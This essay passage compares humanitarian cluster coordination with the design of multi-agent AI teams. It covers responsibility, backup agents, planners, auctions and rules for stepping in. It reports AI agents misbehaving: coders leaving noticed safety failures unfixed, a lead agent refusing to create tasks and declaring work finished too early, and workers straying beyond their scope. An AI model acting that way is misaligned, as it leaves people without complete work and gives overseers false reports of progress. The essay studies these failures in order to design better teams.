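*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a team needs someone responsible for the whole. In its experiment, Claude agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a project manager agent divided it among eight coders.

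With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two other models.

These teams already had a coordinator, so dividing up the work was not enough. The Mythos Preview coders finished their own parts, but they were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program or to fix the failures they noticed. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Neither did having agents review each other's work or making coders report concerns to the project manager.

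Making one coder answerable for the safety of the whole program and letting it change any file helped most. This raised the share of cases caught by an average of about 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team, although the results were uneven for two of the five models. Adding a shared document of safety requirements increased the gain to 32 points and made it more reliable.

This closely resembles the case for a cluster lead, but the lead didn't improve the team's work in every way. Catching more cases meant spending more money, so the experiment shows that a team gives a goal more weight when one of its agents is responsible for it. An agent responsible for costs might have pushed the team to spend less. On a second task, recommending news articles, the teams also did worse on safety, but lapses in responsibility explained less of the difference.

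The most serious objection concerns power. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study procedures in which agents act one after another and know every earlier move. They count an agent as responsible for a result if it could have prevented that result whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused when two or more agents are responsible for the same result. They prove that a procedure can rule out diffusion only if one agent always ends up able to choose alone among all the possible results. With only two agents, one of them must have that power from the start.

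Responsibility is perfectly clear only when one agent decides unchecked, which is too risky for serious decisions. A lead agent can have the authority to start and repair work without the authority to stop others from checking it. This makes responsibility a little less clear, but a lead that is a copy of the other agents may make the same mistakes they would, and an independent check could catch them.

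### A backup with a trigger and a budget

Cluster leads had a duty to act as provider of last resort, but the duty had no agreed threshold and often no money behind it. Center for Disaster Philanthropy's *UN IASC Cluster Approach* describes lead agencies as "expected to mobilize" enough staff, funds and materials from their own country offices. An operator of AI agents can instead provide the resources along with the duty. Tomašev and colleagues suggest contracts that name a backup agent and set a deadline for the first agent to prove its progress. If the first agent misses it, the contract sends the backup both the task and a payment.

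It's hard to choose a good deadline. Suppose an operator gives out 1,000 tasks, and 50 of the agents fail completely. Of the 950 that would succeed, 20 per cent need more than two hours and 2 per cent need more than four. A two-hour deadline would trigger 190 unneeded backups. A four-hour deadline would trigger only 19, but each of the 50 failed tasks would wait two more hours for a backup. The longer deadline is clearly better when the delay only makes a report late, but it may not be when a district is without water.

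Automatic triggers can also go off repeatedly when they shouldn't. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a task could bounce between two barely qualified agents, or that one failure could set off a wave of reassignments. They propose waiting periods and rising fees for repeated transfers.

Under Naumov and Tao's definition, a backup always diffuses responsibility. If the first agent and the backup both fail to supply a district, each could have prevented the gap, so both are responsible. That seems acceptable as long as the backup, unlike the onlookers at Goodin's beach, has a signal that shows exactly when its turn has come.

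### Keeping the coordinator out of the work

In the clusters, a coordinator who also ran a programme had a conflict of interest and too little time. AI agents may not have the conflict, but they can still have too much to do. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a version of Cursor's system in which one lead agent planned, researched, assigned tasks, reviewed code, edited it, merged it and judged when the job was done. The agent began to pause at random, do the work itself, refuse to create more than a few narrow tasks and declare the job finished too early. In the final design, the top planner writes no code and can hand parts of the project to other planners, each of which is fully responsible for its part.

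A coordinator that does none of the work itself may lose track of how it is going, as cluster leads without field operations did. Lin's workers therefore end each task with a note telling the planner what they did, what they found and what concerns they have. Writing these notes is less of a burden for AI agents than for aid workers, who have to write such reports after a long day.

The separation isn't worthwhile for small jobs. Tomašev and colleagues note that negotiating, checking and handing over a task can take more effort than the task is worth, so an agent should do short, low-risk work directly.

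### Assigning the boundaries

School toilets were overlooked even though the water and education clusters each had a lead, and pairs of coding agents have failed in much the same way where their parts of the work met. Making an agent answerable for each boundary, as well as each area, could help, but it soon becomes impractical because ten areas have 45 possible boundaries and 100 areas have 4,950.

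Layers of planners make it easier to assign responsibility for the boundaries between areas. If one planner assigns areas to two others, it is also responsible for the boundary between them, and nobody has to list the boundaries in advance. Humanitarian Coordinators were supposed to handle the boundaries between clusters but often had too little time and information. An AI planner could become overloaded too, but an operator can add another layer of planners more easily than the UN can hire officials.

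Agents with different owners may have no common planner. Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility should then follow the contracts between agents. If agent A hires B and B hires C, B answers to A for C's work, even if C is at fault. In long chains, certain agents would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human who gave the original instruction. This rule doesn't cover two agents with no contract between them, such as one that builds a school and another that digs latrines nearby, so their owners would have to agree on a common lead.

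### Assignments that expire

Clusters often stayed open because nobody had a strong reason to close them. To avoid this, AI agents' assignments could end by default. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital credential that links an agent to a responsible human and lets it take certain actions until a set time. The credential can also be withdrawn sooner. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes further limits, such as capping how many times agents can pass an authority on, or requiring several people to approve it.

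An expiry date can itself create a gap. If an agent's assignment to a district lapses and nobody renews it, nobody is responsible for the district, as happened with Darfur's camps. When an assignment expires, the agent should lose its permission to spend money or change things, and the duty to watch the district should pass to a named successor or to the human who made the assignment.

Frequent changes also make it harder to know whom to contact. *Empowering Humanitarian Leadership* (2025), a paper for the Humanitarian Reset, says aid agencies deploy clusters systematically because clusters are predictable, yet recommends adapting coordination to each setting. AI agents can adapt more because they can instantly look up the current lead in a shared directory. People who need help can't do that, so they should have one contact that stays the same when assignments change.

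### Affected people and human authorities

Even agents that want only to help can be wrong about what people want. The Center for Global Development complains that affected people's priorities reach the aid system only through structures built largely around big organizations. Identical AI agents could do worse, because they are likely to share the same mistakes, while different aid agencies make different ones. One safeguard would be to let residents report a gap directly and have their report start the countdown for the backup to step in, so that help doesn't depend on an agent agreeing there is a problem.

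In *Agent-Native Applications*, agents do much of the assessment and coordination, and people keep control of high-stakes decisions. This is sensible only if few decisions count as high-stakes. Reviewing 1,000 requests at two minutes each would take a person about 33 hours. Tomašev and colleagues expect overseers who get too many requests to start approving them without looking. They also warn against including a person merely to take the blame for decisions that person can't really control.

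Human authorities can be part of the problem, as Sudan's government was. According to *The State of Humanitarian Shelter and Settlements 2018* (2018), coordination has to adapt to the government's primary role but sometimes promotes humanitarian action "in spite of" the government. Aid organizations decide at their own risk when to act in spite of a government, and they often disagree. AI agents should leave that decision to them. If one model wrongly concluded that a government was obstructing aid, a thousand copies might act on the mistake before anyone could challenge it.

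### A lead, a task list, an auction or a scheduler

An operator could also do without a standing lead and use another method to match agents with tasks.

| Method | Who takes a task | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing lead | Agents choose, and a named agent answers for the rest | Different owners, or needs nobody has listed | The lead may itself fail |
| Claiming from a list | The first free agent that wants it | Many small, separate tasks | Unpopular and unlisted tasks wait |
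| Auction | The agent with the best bid | Costs that only the agents know | Every agent may decline |
| Central scheduler | The agent that the scheduler picks | One operator with good information | One bad decision affects everyone |

How well agents can claim their own tasks depends on how the claiming system works. Carlini's 16 agents each reserved a task by creating a small file for it, and if two wanted the same task, the software made the second choose another. At Cursor, agents had to lock a single shared file and spent most of their time waiting for it. Carlini's agents usually took the next most obvious problem. He assigned some less obvious jobs, such as removing duplicate code and writing documentation, to particular agents.

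An auction can use cost information that a scheduler lacks. Suppose three companies' agents could supply a district for $400, $700 and $900. A scheduler that doesn't know these costs and picks at random would pay $667 on average, while an auction with honest bids would select the $400 offer. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) similarly objects that central planners assume full information and ignore private costs.

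But an auction can leave a task unassigned. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), the agent with the highest bid acts, and if every agent bids zero, none does. An experiment loses one turn when this happens, but in a real district it could leave people without water. Honest agents can also overestimate their own abilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends considering each agent's record on similar tasks, and Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, adjust agents' stated confidence to reflect their actual competence before the auction.

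A central scheduler is the natural choice when one operator owns all the agents, but its mistakes spread. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that if the central agent divides a job badly, the other agents generally can't see enough of the whole job to notice.

Combining methods seems better than choosing one. In their survey *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications*, Sun, Yang and Lyu (2025) likewise call mixtures of hierarchical and decentralized coordination a promising direction. A single operator could let a scheduler or a task list handle ordinary work and assign one agent to look for missing tasks. Several owners could auction tasks and agree on a lead that must take any task that gets no bids or report it to a human. The lead would then have much less to do than a cluster lead, because other methods would settle most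 choices.

### When the assigned agent fails

Srinivasan and colleagues' coders sometimes saw a harmful failure and left it alone because it was outside their task. Still, agents shouldn't fix everything they see, because taking initiative beyond their assigned scope can also cause unsafe outcomes, as the same paper notes. Lin found that when Cursor required every change to be free of errors, workers left their own tasks to fix irrelevant things, and many got in each other's way trying to repair the same fault. The company did better when it tolerated a small, steady number of errors and left each one to whichever agent became responsible for it.

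An agent can also be wrong about whether another has failed. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 assignments have failed, and an observer recognizes all 10 but also wrongly concludes that 5 per cent of the other 990 have failed. It will count about 60 failures, and about 50 of them will be false alarms. If it stepped in every time, about five out of six interventions would be mistakes.

An agent that sees work apparently going undone should first ask the assigned agent whether it is handling it. An aid worker may need days to find out whether another agency's trucks are coming, but an AI agent can usually get an answer, or notice that there isn't one, within seconds. If the assigned agent doesn't reply, the observer should tell the backup and the lead. It should act itself only if serious harm is likely before either of them could respond, its permissions already allow the action, and somebody could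 undo it. Similarly, Tomašev and colleagues would allow failed work to be reassigned automatically when the failure is reversible, but would stop the task or call in a human when it is irreversible and the stakes are high.

These conditions will sometimes be too strict. An agent may fail to prevent an irreversible harm because the only way to prevent it is also irreversible and no human answers in time. Operators who can foresee such emergencies should decide beforehand which agent may act and within what limits, as a hospital authorizes certain staff to treat an unconscious patient.

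If ten identical agents noticed the same failure, they would all meet the conditions at the same moment and all step in, so they also need an order. Agent 1 could act at once, agent 2 after ten seconds if no other agent has announced that it is handling the failure, agent 3 after twenty, and so on. Even if the first four agents are out of action, help starts within 40 seconds, and if the announcements arrive promptly, only one agent steps in.
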